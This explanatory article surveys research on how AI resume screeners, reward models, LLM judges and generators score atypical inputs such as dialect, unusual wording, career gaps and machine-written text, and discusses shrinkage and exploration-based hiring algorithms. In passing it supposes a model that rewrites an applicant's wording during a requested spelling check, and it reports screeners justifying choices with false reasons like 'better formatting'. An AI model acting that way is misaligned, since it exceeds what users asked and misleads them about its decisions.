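# Penalties for atypical inputs in AI rankers, reward models and generators

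## What makes an input atypical, and when a low score is a penalty

AI systems that screen job applications, order search results, grade essays or write text often rate an unusual item below an ordinary one. The unusual item may be worse and deserve the lower rating. It receives an atypicality penalty if it gets a lower score, a lower rank or a smaller chance of appearing in the output than an equally good but more typical item.

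In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested whether language models mark down informal writing. They wrote answers to twenty essay questions in standard academic English, then rewrote each one in casual, slangy prose with the same argument. Two open models, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, graded both versions from 1 to 10. The researchers instructed the models to grade content only and not to take marks off for informal language. LLaMA still scored the casual versions 1.90 points lower on average, and Qwen 1.20 points lower. Rewriting twenty mathematics answers in the same style (one solution now began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides") made no difference that the researchers could distinguish from chance. Slang measurably lowered scores only on the essays, where the grader had no right answer to check against. One weakness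 is that the three researchers wrote both versions of every essay themselves, and no outside grader confirmed that the slang versions argue equally well.

### Four kinds of system and their training

A ranker orders documents or candidates, and a person usually sees only the top of the list. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had language models score each resume separately, given a list of the job's requirements. A higher score meant a higher rank. With a cut-off, small differences in score can matter a great deal. If 200 people apply and a recruiter reads only the top ten resumes, the eleventh goes unread even if it scored only slightly below the tenth.

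A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where an annotator, typically a crowd worker, has marked the better one. They then train a second model to write answers that score highly, so a quirk in the reward model can spread to everything the second model writes.

A judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare texts. Jadhav and colleagues asked for a mark out of ten. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, instead showed their judges two stories, labeled A and B, and recorded the probability that the model's next word would be "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities, because judges tend to favor one position regardless of the text in it.

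A generator writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one.

The same model often serves as both judge and generator, and it has usually been trained in several stages. It starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text from a very large collection of writing. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning comes next and uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from these comparisons, and its scores guide the training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025, *Rejected Dialects*). Zephyr, an open model family, went from base model to SFT to DPO.

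Unusual text can score lower at any of these stages. A base model gives low probability to kinds of writing that were rare in its training text. Annotators can then favor familiar text, a tendency that *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls typicality bias. This preference penalizes unusual text only to the extent that it remains when the answers are equally useful.

### Surprise and perplexity

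Typicality is how probable an item is under some reference model or data set. For text, the usual measure is surprise, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gave to each token that actually came next:

surprise = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Surprise is measured in nats, a unit named after the natural logarithm. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the surprise. Low surprise or low perplexity means the text is predictable.

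Take a line from a resume, "Managed a small team", and suppose that each word is one token. The probabilities here are invented.

| Token | Probability, given what came before | Surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Managed | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| small | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| team | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The four surprises add up to 5.52, so the average is 1.38 nats and the perplexity is about 4.0. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely words at each step. Suppose "Shepherded" replaces "Managed" and has a probability of 0.002, while the probabilities of the other three words stay the same. The new word has a surprise of 6.21 nats, which raises the average to 2.53 and the perplexity to 12.6. Changing to an unusual verb has tripled the perplexity, even though the candidate's experience is the same.

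These figures also depend on the length of the text. In a twenty-word passage that was otherwise as predictable as the original line, the same swap would raise perplexity only from 4.0 to 5.0. Very short texts have a further problem, which is that the model has little or no context for its predictions. Mostly for this reason, a story in Nik Khah and Bahreini's work that consisted of the single word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token. They fixed this by placing the writing prompt before each story and averaging over the story's tokens only.

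The prompt also changes the number in ordinary cases. After a job advertisement from a sheep farm, "Shepherded" might be the most likely opening.

Different reference models can also disagree about which of two sets of texts is more typical. Nik Khah and Bahreini compared stories from different training stages of OLMo-2, another open model family. When they measured with Mistral-7B, an unrelated base model, the SFT stories were 9.2% less surprising than the OLMo-2 base model's stories, and the DPO stories were only 7.0% less surprising. By this measure, the step from SFT to DPO made the writing slightly less typical. They also measured how much easier the stories were to predict for OLMo-2's final model than for its base model, and by that measure the DPO stories were much more typical than the SFT stories. A claim that a text is "high-perplexity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing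 the model and the prompt.

### Wording, combinations and dialects

"Shepherded a small team" is atypical because of its wording. The writer could have said the same thing in more common words, and a language model's surprisal directly reflects the difference.

A resume in conventional prose can also describe an atypical person, one with a rare combination of features. Suppose three traits each occur independently in one applicant in ten. Only one applicant in a thousand has all three, so a model trained on a company's 5,000 past hiring records would have about five such people to learn from. *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) makes this argument about disability, which has many dimensions and which people can have in more than one form. There may be too few people with a given type and severity of disability to form a pattern that machine learning can find. Developers often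 treat such records as noise. They also tend to prefer simpler models, whose predictions for these people may be poor or unfairly negative. Perplexity is of little use here because entirely predictable sentences can describe an atypical person.

Millions of people may write in a dialect that is scarce in the training data. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave nine base models the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American English. The models' loss was about 0.56 nats per token higher on the African American English versions, which amounts to a perplexity about 75% higher. Tokenization may explain some of this gap, since "building" can be a single token while "buildin'" may split into three. But when Yang forced instruction-tuned models to read the text character by character, the dialect gap in accuracy did not systematically shrink.

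The evidence indicates that models penalize dialects for more than improbable wording, perhaps because of learned associations with the people who speak them. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compares dialect text with standard German in which the researchers had altered each word with a probability of 50%. The models showed more bias against the dialect than against the altered text on every trait tested except "friendly". Yang's results point in the same direction, since African American English lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, more than any of the typing errors or translations in the comparison.

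High surprise does not always bring a low score, either. Yang also tested ten reward models on matched problems in the two dialects. On average, they scored the standard version slightly higher for algorithm problems and the dialect version slightly higher for planning problems. Showing that an input is atypical therefore does not show that a system penalizes it, which has to be tested separately.

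### When a low score is a penalty

For a typical item x and an atypical item y of equal quality, the gap is s(x) − s(y), where s is the system's score. The system penalizes atypical items if the average gap over many such pairs is above zero.

The average matters because a single pair shows very little. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that models do not reliably abstain when they rank equally qualified candidates, so one candidate can be ranked above another without being better qualified. The direction matters as well. Chen and Xiao changed the presentation of resumes without changing the qualifications, and every language model they tested reversed more than a quarter of its pairwise decisions. Such instability is bad for applicants, but it is a penalty only if the reversals mostly go against the unusual version.

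It is hard to judge whether an atypical input is as good as a typical one. Improbable text is sometimes faulty and deserves a low score. Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, points out that a word can have low probability because it adds useful information or because somebody misspelled it, and that the model's probabilities alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases. High probability doesn't guarantee quality either. Yoshida recounts a machine translation experiment in which the model's most probable output was empty for 51.8% of the inputs. In another experiment, with the language model GPT-2, crowd workers' ratings of text rose with its likelihood up to a point and then fell.

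So researchers can't tell whether there is a penalty just by checking whether surprise correlates with low scores. They need pairs that differ in typicality but in nothing else that matters, and these are hard to make. When Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get a small model to write stories that were good but hard to predict, several came out incoherent.

Even when a test compares the same text in two styles, the rewriting can itself distort the result. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on pairs of texts in mainstream and African American English. When software had produced the dialect version by applying rules, all 17 preferred the mainstream text. When people had written both versions, six models preferred the mainstream text, nine preferred the dialect and two showed no clear preference. One possible reason for the difference is that the rules produce stilted dialect, which would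 deserve a somewhat lower score. Another is that the human-written pairs came largely from social media and had no prompts, so they were unlike the material that reward models normally score. These results cannot show which explanation is right.

Human ratings are the obvious alternative, but raters may share the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues describe and so underrate unusual items. If they do, an unusual item rated equal to an ordinary one is probably better, and a test built on such pairs will understate the penalty.

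Quality also depends on what the score is for. An examiner of formal academic writing could fairly take marks off for slang, but the essay result is evidence of a penalty because the instructions excluded style from the grading.

### How a generator penalizes

A generator gives no scores, so its penalty shows in what it writes and how often. Yoshida illustrates this with a small model of four-word sentences such as "Joe eats delicious toast". Each slot has one common word, with a probability of 10%, and ninety rare words with 1% each. About two thirds of the sentences drawn at random from this distribution consist entirely of rare words. Yet the single most probable sentence is the one with four common words, at one chance in 10,000, and a program that always picks the most probable sentence will write only that one. Information theorists would not call that sentence "typical", because they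 use the word for outcomes about as probable as the average one, and here those are full of rare words. Yoshida adds that the bland choice may be fine, or even preferable, in technical documentation, but not where the reader wants creativity.

A generator that samples faithfully still produces a rare sentence less often than a common one, so low frequency alone is not a penalty. An unusual answer is penalized if the generator produces it less often than it appears in a target distribution, such as the good answers people give to the same request. In mode collapse, the output concentrates on a few answers although many good ones exist. Mode collapse is not inevitable, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models produce more varied output than the target on some data sets.

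A generator can also make unusual text more typical. Mire and colleagues gave 17 reward models prompts in African American English, again the rule-based kind, and all 17 scored a reply in mainstream English above one in the dialect. A generator trained to raise those scores would learn to answer in mainstream English. This may not hurt the user, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

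Editing is a clearer case because the text belongs to the user. Suppose an applicant asks for a spelling check, and the model changes "Shepherded a small team" to "Managed a small team". The applicant did not ask for that change, and an audit of the resume screener would miss it because the unusual wording never reached the screener.

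## Resume screeners and unconventional presentation

Applicants who reject an AI assistant's edits compete with people who let a model polish their resumes. Most research on wording in resume screening compares resumes in the applicant's own words with resumes polished by a model.

### Summaries written by people and by models

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) uses 2,245 resumes from LiveCareer, a resume-building website, that job seekers wrote before language models came into wide use. The researchers changed only the executive summary, a short self-description with a median length of 50 words. They gave a model the rest of the resume and had it write a new summary of similar length. They then gave the same model both summaries in random order, without the rest of the resume or a job description, and asked it to pick the stronger one.

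The main judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4-turbo, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-7B. Xu and colleagues added two small LLaMA 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to see whether size mattered. All nine models came out in 2023 or 2024, so they are old as of late 2026.

Self-preference here is how often a judge picked its own summary minus how often it picked the human one. A judge that picks its own summary in 91 of 100 pairs has a self-preference of 82 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a raw self-preference between 26 and 98 points.

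The raw gap doesn't establish a penalty, because models may simply write better summaries. Xu and colleagues tried to remove this difference with a regression that predicts which summary in a pair wins. Its inputs include length, use of long words, emotional tone, pronouns and other grammatical features, and how closely the summary matches the rest of the resume. One further input records whether the judge wrote the text. Its coefficient, β, is the advantage that remains when the other inputs are equal, and it converts back into a gap:

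gap = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

After this adjustment, the larger models had gaps of 67% to 82%, which means they would pick their own summary in about 84% to 91% of pairs with matching features. The gap was 28% for Mistral-7B and 11.6% for the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, and the smallest model showed no self-preference.

The regression holds quality fixed by counting words and pronouns, which is crude because it doesn't directly measure whether a summary picks out the two or three facts an employer would care about. So the researchers also recruited 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. Nine of them compared human summaries with those of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA 3.3, thirty pairs each. All three models consistently chose their own text even where the annotators thought the human version was better. This check is more convincing than the regression, although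 it used only three annotators per model.

The two versions may also mention different facts, because the model wrote its summary without seeing the original. Xu and colleagues therefore reran the experiment, asking the models to improve the wording of the human summary while preserving the candidate's experience and qualifications. This is also closer to what many applicants do. The preference weakened overall, but most models still favored the version they had revised, and some gaps still exceeded 90%.

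The evidence that the judges favored their own writing in particular is weaker. When the alternative came from another model, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and LLaMA 3.3 showed little preference either way. DeepSeek-V3 did favor its own summaries, with adjusted gaps of 12% and 15.5%, but none of the three models showed a statistically significant self-preference when human judgments set the standard of quality. No judge compared a human summary with one by a different model, so a general preference for machine-written prose could explain much of the result. So could the low perplexity of a model's own text, which the regression did not include. In either case, applicants who write their own summaries are penalized for their wording, but nobody has shown that the most unusual summaries are penalized the most.

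### From a preference to a shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations, with 30 runs in each. Each run entered five candidates twice, once with a human-written summary and once with one written by the judge. The judge then shortlisted four of the ten resumes. An impartial judge would pick two of each kind on average. Resumes with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

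If these percentages are ratios, the upper figure means that about 2.5 of the four places went to machine-written summaries instead of two. The paper also uses "more likely" for differences between selection rates, and if it does so here, the imbalance is larger. The simulation assumes that half the pool uses the same model as the employer, which simplifies measurement but is probably not true of many applicant pools.

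The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the resume and to judge only the quality of the content. In the second, they had the original model vote alongside the two very small LLaMA models.

| Judge | Gap before | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
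| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to self-recognition, a model's ability to identify text it wrote, and they designed both remedies to disrupt self-recognition. The instruction helped LLaMA a great deal and the other two models much less. Since it also told the models to focus on quality, its success with LLaMA is only weak evidence that self-recognition causes the bias.

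The vote is probably less effective than it looks. If coin flips replaced the two small models, the majority would agree with the large model in three quarters of pairs. That would cut any gap exactly in half, so GPT-4o's 82% would fall to 41%. The actual vote reduced the gap somewhat further, but much of the improvement could come from added noise, which would also make the panel worse at recognizing a summary that really is stronger.

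### Newer models and a complete application

Results from 2023 and 2024 may not carry over to current systems. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same audit of racial bias on fourteen models. The only 2023 model favored white applicants by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either showed no gap or favored Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. A bias toward machine-written text could change just as quickly.

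*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent test of writing tools. Eleven models wrote cover letters for fifty candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the judges saw only the letter, they scored Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters 0.45 points above the average letter for the same candidate. They scored letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, 0.53 points below that average. When the judges could also see the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage for any writing model shrank to 0.12 points. Some self-preference remained, with DeepSeek V4 Flash giving its own letters an extra 0.22 points, though Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own essentially nothing extra.

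These differences are much smaller than the gap of 82%, but the two studies measured different things. A forced choice between two summaries doesn't record how strongly the judge prefers one, so a judge that always rated one kind of summary a tenth of a point higher would choose it every time. Xu and colleagues also withheld the rest of the resume, and Pagan and colleagues' results suggest that style affects a judge's decision less when the judge has more facts. Forced choices are also affected by judges' tendency to favor one position, which Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found again in a test of four models on 210 resumes. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did.

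Pagan and colleagues also measured how these differences affect who makes a cut-off. In the most lopsided case they tried, the 25 stronger candidates for a job wrote with Llama-3.1-8B and the 25 weaker ones with DeepSeek V3.2. When all the candidates used the same model, noise pushed about two of the stronger ones out of the top 25. The mismatch pushed out about 1.8 more.

The judges favored letters that were similar to the job advertisement and, to a much lesser extent, letters that were readable. Twenty measured features of the text explained nearly all the variation in scores that the writer's identity explained, so a hidden signature that judges recognize could explain little more. A letter may resemble the advertisement because it addresses what the employer asked for, which merits a higher score, or because it repeats the employer's vocabulary, which unfairly disadvantages applicants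 who describe the same skill in other words. Pagan and colleagues did not separate these two explanations. They also had no human-written letters, so their results can't show whether newer models still prefer machine prose to human prose.

### The same facts in five forms

Chen and Xiao controlled the facts much more tightly and found that screeners often reverse their decisions when presentation changes. They took 17 occupations from O*NET, a US database of jobs and the skills they require, and invented six candidates for each: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They wrote five versions of each of the 102 candidates' resumes. The original used bullet points. The others added redundant phrases, turned the bullets into paragraphs, polished the prose as an AI assistant would, or imitated the scrambled text that software can produce when it extracts words from a file. An automatic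 check rejected any version that lost a required fact or added a skill, and 505 of the 510 versions passed.

The researchers report validity, the share of pairs in which the candidate they built to be stronger scores higher. They also report the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes when both resumes switch from bullet points to another format.

| Screener | Validity | Flip rate |
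|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.781 | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.644 | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.611 | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.576 | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.551 | 28.5% |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 0.488 | 4.0% |

All of the language models are small, and an employer using a leading commercial model would probably see higher validity. Even the best of these small models flipped nearly three in ten decisions. The flip rate is not an error rate, because a flip can correct a mistake, and flips include cases where a tie appears or disappears.

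The flip rate also doesn't measure a penalty for unusual presentation. Suppose a screener gives candidate A 7 points and candidate B 6 when both use bullet points, but takes a point off each when both use paragraphs. A still wins, 6 to 5, so the flip rate is zero despite the penalty. Random score changes could flip many decisions with no average penalty. A consistent penalty hurts A when A uses paragraphs and B doesn't, but Chen and Xiao did not compare resumes in different forms. Their scores could still be used to measure the penalty, by subtracting each candidate's paragraph score from the same candidate's bullet-point score and averaging the results.

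Keyword matching has the lowest flip rate in the table because the rewritten resumes mostly kept the phrases used in the job criteria. An applicant who described a required skill in unfamiliar terms might do very badly with such a system. These experiments change who wrote the text, how long it is or how it is laid out, but none varies only how improbable the wording is in equally good resumes.

According to Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* (2026), 90% of US employers use AI to sort and rank job seekers, and most rely on the same few vendors. If one vendor's system reacts arbitrarily to a resume's layout, the applicant could therefore be marked down by many employers. Such reactions would matter less if each employer's system reacted differently, since bad luck with one would often be balanced by good luck with another.

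### Larger models and real resumes

Castleman, Shen and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They generated resumes that met exactly the required qualifications in real job advertisements. They then removed one to three of these, or added one to three preferred qualifications, so that they knew which resume in a pair was better. When the resumes differed by one qualification, the share of correct choices ranged from 44% for Llama 3.3 70B to 93% for Claude Sonnet 4. With a difference of three, the best models reached 99%. Most of the errors were refusals to choose a winner, an option that a system producing a ranked list may not have.

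When Castleman and colleagues tested the models on real, anonymized software-engineering resumes from Reddit instead of generated ones, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average. GPT-5 dropped from 94% to 87%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%. The researchers say this is likely because real resumes vary more in language and leave more to the reader's interpretation.

Lower accuracy on irregular resumes can hurt strong applicants who write unusually, even without an atypicality penalty that lowers the average score. If a screener can't tell a strong unusual resume from a weak one, it will tend to rate both as middling. That helps the weak applicant, but the strong one may miss a shortlist drawn only from the top scores.

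The models' explanations for their choices were also unreliable. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models sometimes rated them as tied and then chose one for "better formatting", even though the formatting was much the same. This feedback could lead a rejected applicant to change a layout that had nothing wrong with it.

### Career gaps

Evidence on unusual careers is much more limited than evidence on wording. There are fewer audits, several are small, and matched pairs are harder to make because adding a two-year gap to a resume changes a fact about the candidate, while rewording a sentence can preserve its meaning.

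*MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening* (Moone, 2026) describes a test by business students at the University of Illinois of a language model that scored resumes. The students wrote 20 job descriptions, with a baseline resume and four altered versions for each. The model clearly marked down resumes with unexplained gaps of one or two years, and it also marked down those stuffed with keywords from the job description. Changes in tone and in the prestige of universities and employers had no statistically significant effect, but a sample this small could easily miss a modest one. Part of the deduction for gaps may be fair if the gap left the candidate with less total experience.

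NYU's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* describes an earlier experiment that added parental-leave gaps to resumes and asked early chatbots, including Bard and Claude, whether a resume belonged to a given job category. That task is fairly different from ranking applicants for one job, and the chatbots are now very old.

Models sound more generous when asked for their opinion. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models statements about candidates with employment gaps, in twelve languages. They paired each statement with a mirror image to cancel out any tendency to agree with everything. All ten models leaned toward the view that people with gaps are equally capable. The Illinois result gives reason to doubt that such answers predict how a model will score an actual resume, though the two studies did not compare the same models on both tasks.

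### A matching system that ignores dates

The best evidence against a general penalty for irregular careers comes from a different type of system. In *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2025) studied a recruitment company that uses an AI matching tool to search its candidate database. They interviewed two recruiters and a developer and mapped the whole process, including the information available at each step and what each step does to it. They then looked for paths from a candidate's features to an unfair outcome. If a step discards information that nothing later in the system can reconstruct, that information can't affect the result.

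The tool extracts features from each CV and the job description, compares them by similarity of meaning and by fixed rules, and combines the results in a weighted sum. It then adjusts the total for distance from the employer and passes the top-ranked CVs to a recruiter. According to the interviews, the extraction step does not record dates or lengths of employment, so the tool cannot detect a gap. A varied career may help, because it gives the tool more skills and experience to match. Brännström and colleagues found no structural way for the tool to penalize an irregular career. They reached the same conclusion about little-known schools and employers, since the tool keeps job titles but not the names of institutions.

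This is a strong argument for gaps if the developer described the tool correctly, because it doesn't depend on a sample of resumes or on a model's behavior staying the same. But the researchers had no hiring outcomes to check it against. The argument is also weaker for people whose work was unusual. The tool still compares the meaning of extracted features, and a rare job title could match poorly with a standard vacancy even when the skills are the same. Brännström and colleagues list information lost during extraction and misalignment during the comparison as potential biases.

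The recruiter and the client have much more information than the tool receives, and either can still reject someone over an employment gap even if the tool's ranking ignores it. The tool also shows a ranked list without scores, so a recruiter can't tell when the candidates at the top and bottom are nearly equal.

By contrast, a language model that reads an entire resume has access to every date and university name. Employers could remove dates before scoring, but they would lose information about whether a skill is recent.

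### Career changes, unfamiliar schools and newcomers

None of these audits isolates the effect of changing fields. A test would need to compare two candidates with the same relevant skills, one of whom acquired them in another occupation. It would also need an independent reason to think that both would do the job equally well. Claims that screeners penalize career changers will rest mostly on analogy until someone runs such a test.

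Schools are easier to test because a researcher can replace one school's name with another. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) swapped in Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known colleges across 40 occupational groups. They tested twelve models, the newest being GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1. School names affected scores in more occupations than gender or race did, including 40% of occupations for LLaMA 3.1.

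The effects in the newer models were very small, though. Compared with Ivy League graduates, LLaMA 3.1 scored graduates of women's colleges up to 0.034 points lower on a ten-point scale and graduates of historically Black colleges up to 0.031 points higher. These figures are averages over groups of occupations, so larger effects in opposite directions may have canceled out. Many of the colleges in these two groups are well known, so the comparison is a poor test of how the model scores graduates of a school it has hardly encountered.

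A foreign degree may put an applicant at a disadvantage because of the country, the obscurity of the school, or both. According to *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), earlier studies had found effects of country of origin and of educational prestige in hiring, but none had varied the two independently. Those studies therefore can't show which factor might hurt an applicant from an excellent university that few American employers have heard of.

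LLM screeners can also penalize people for being new to a labor market. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, built 10,800 profiles of software developers from attributes on a European freelance marketplace and paired each with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated the chance that the client would hire each freelancer. Education and the type of past employer made little difference. The model lowered its estimates most for freelancers with too little experience and for those with no history on the platform. Because every attribute varied independently, the deduction for having no platform history is separate from any deduction for inexperience or mismatched skills.

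A client hiring once has good reason to prefer a freelancer with five completed projects and a high rating over one with no record. The platform's position is different because it will make thousands of matches. If its ranking always puts newcomers near the bottom, few of them will get the first project that would show how good they are.

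## A hiring algorithm that gives credit for uncertainty

Employers have little evidence about either a freelancer with no history on a platform or a job applicant with an unusual background. The middling ratings that keep strong but unusual candidates off a shortlist may be the most accurate guesses available.

### Why estimates move toward the average

Suppose an employer wants to know a candidate's true quality but sees only a signal of it, such as a test score, that contains random error. If quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions, the best estimate lies between the signal and the average quality of all candidates:

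estimate = mean + reliability × (signal − mean)

reliability = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

The employer takes the score at face value when its reliability is 1 and assigns everyone the mean when its reliability is 0, because the score then carries no information. Statisticians call this adjustment toward the mean shrinkage.

Suppose two candidates both have a true quality of 80, in a population with a mean of 50, and both score 80 on a test. The test has a reliability of 0.8 for the first candidate but only 0.4 for the second, perhaps because its designers never tried it on people with the second candidate's background. Their estimated qualities are 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 and 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 62. An employer who interviews everyone with an estimate above 70 will interview only the first candidate, and the second would have needed a score above 100 to get an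 interview.

Shrinkage raises weak candidates' estimates. If two people both have a quality and a score of 30, the one with the less reliable score gets an estimate of 42 and the other gets 34. Across a population, these gains and losses cancel out, so the average estimate is 50 whatever the reliability. But the strong candidate loses an interview because of a lower estimate, while the weak candidate's higher estimate is still too low to get one.

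This matters more as the cutoff rises. The table assumes two groups whose true quality has the same distribution, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Cutoff | Share of estimates above it, reliability 0.8 | Share above it, reliability 0.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 22.8% | 14.6% | 1.6 |
| 70 | 6.8% | 1.8% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 1.3% | 0.08% | 16 |

A model trained on past hires may also shrink its estimates because it has too little data on what an unusual feature predicts. LASSO, a common training method, penalizes the size of every weight to keep the model from fitting noise. If only five past applicants studied theater, a separate weight for theater barely improves the predictions, so LASSO will probably set it to zero. A theater graduate then gets the same estimate as someone with a more common degree and an otherwise identical record, even if theater graduates are unusually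 good at the job.

### Statistical discrimination

Economists have studied this problem as statistical discrimination since the 1970s. *The statistical theory of racism and sexism* (Phelps, 1972) presented an early model, which assumed that Black workers had lower average ability than white workers but varied more. The greater variation makes a test more reliable for Black workers. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) restated the model with the formula above and disputed its assumptions. It cited evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less reliably for Black students, and therefore made the test less reliable for Black workers. It also assumed that average ability was equal.

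They also denied that shrinkage alone amounts to economic discrimination, which they defined as unequal average pay for groups with equal average productivity. If everyone gets a job and is paid what the employer estimates they are worth, the employer underpays the strong members of the group with unreliable scores and overpays the weak ones, but the group's average pay is fair.

This defense fails if employers dislike risk, because they may then subtract a penalty that grows with their uncertainty about a worker. Aigner and Cain doubted that this could explain large pay gaps, because big firms can absorb a few bad hires and employers less averse to risk would bid up the wages of underpaid workers. The defense also fails if employers hire only above a cutoff, an idea they took from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. They thought it applied better to college admissions than to the labor market,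 and concluded that statistical theories probably do not explain most discrimination in pay. But a resume screener that rejects nearly everyone applies a cutoff much as a selective college does.

Cornell and Welch (1996) showed that a large pool of applicants can produce discrimination even if everyone knows that the groups are equal and no employer prefers their own. Employers only need to judge people from their own background more accurately and hire whoever they rate highest. That applicant is then likely to share the employer's background. A larger pool acts like a higher cutoff in the table, because the person hired needs a higher estimate.

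These models assume that employers know the true average of each group. Aigner and Cain argued that employers who persistently got these averages wrong would lose out to competitors. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) explains how such mistakes could last. In its model, firms must learn how workers' characteristics relate to skill, but firms ignore the value of learning when they hire. They rarely hire from a minority they underestimate, so they get little evidence that would correct them. Even a slight imbalance in group sizes often leads to this persistent underestimation. Komiyama and Noda propose subsidies or the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority candidate. Temporary measures can work because the underlying problem is a lack of data.

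### Three algorithms and a bonus

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested whether a screening algorithm could gather the missing data itself. They used 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in business and data analysis. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their resumes, and the company hired about 10% of the people it interviewed.

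The algorithms predicted whether an applicant, if interviewed, would receive and accept an offer. They used 106 features, including degrees, work history, race and gender. The company's software reduced each application to a fixed set of fields, so penalties for resume wording are unlikely to explain the results.

The simplest kind of screening algorithm is static. A firm trains it once on past outcomes and keeps using it, which Li and colleagues describe as common practice. They first trained their own supervised algorithm on interviews from 2016 and 2017, then retrained it after every 100 new applicants, adding the outcomes of those it had selected. It never selects applicants in order to learn from their outcomes.

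The third algorithm does. Called an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, it starts with the same estimates and adds an exploration bonus:

score = estimate + 1.96 × bonus

bonus = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

V = Σ (xⱼ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄)ᵀ

Here x is the applicant's list of features, x̄ is the average list, and V adds up how much the features vary, separately and together, over the past applicants j in the training data. The bonus is large for applicants far from the average, especially on features that rarely vary in the records, and it shrinks as records accumulate. The weight of 1.96 puts the score near the top of a 95% confidence interval, so the algorithm ranks applicants by how good they could plausibly be.

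The applicant in the earlier example has three independent traits that each occur in one person in ten. With 5,000 past records and no other features, the bonus is 0.073 for that applicant and 0.008 for someone with none of the traits. After weighting, these bonuses add 0.14 and 0.02 to the score. That is a big difference when the average interviewee has a 0.10 chance of being hired.

The bonus may still be too small. The formula treats the traits separately, and about 500 past applicants have any given one, but only about five have all three. A model whose only feature was the whole combination would give a bonus of 0.45. Unless the traits' effects are additive, the formula therefore understates the uncertainty about people whose traits are individually common but rarely occur together.

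### Outcomes for people the company never interviewed

An algorithm may select someone the recruiters rejected, and nobody knows whether the company would have hired that person. Li and colleagues dealt with these missing outcomes in three ways.

They began with the 2,275 people whom the company interviewed in 2018 and 2019, whose outcomes they knew. To compare the algorithms with recruiters, they trained another model to imitate the recruiters' choices, then had each model pick its top half of the interviewees. Among the people picked by only one of the updating algorithm and the imitation model, the company had hired 17% of the algorithm's picks and 7% of the imitation model's. For the UCB algorithm, the figures were 17% and 6%. This comparison requires no guesses about missing outcomes, but it leaves out everyone the recruiters turned away.

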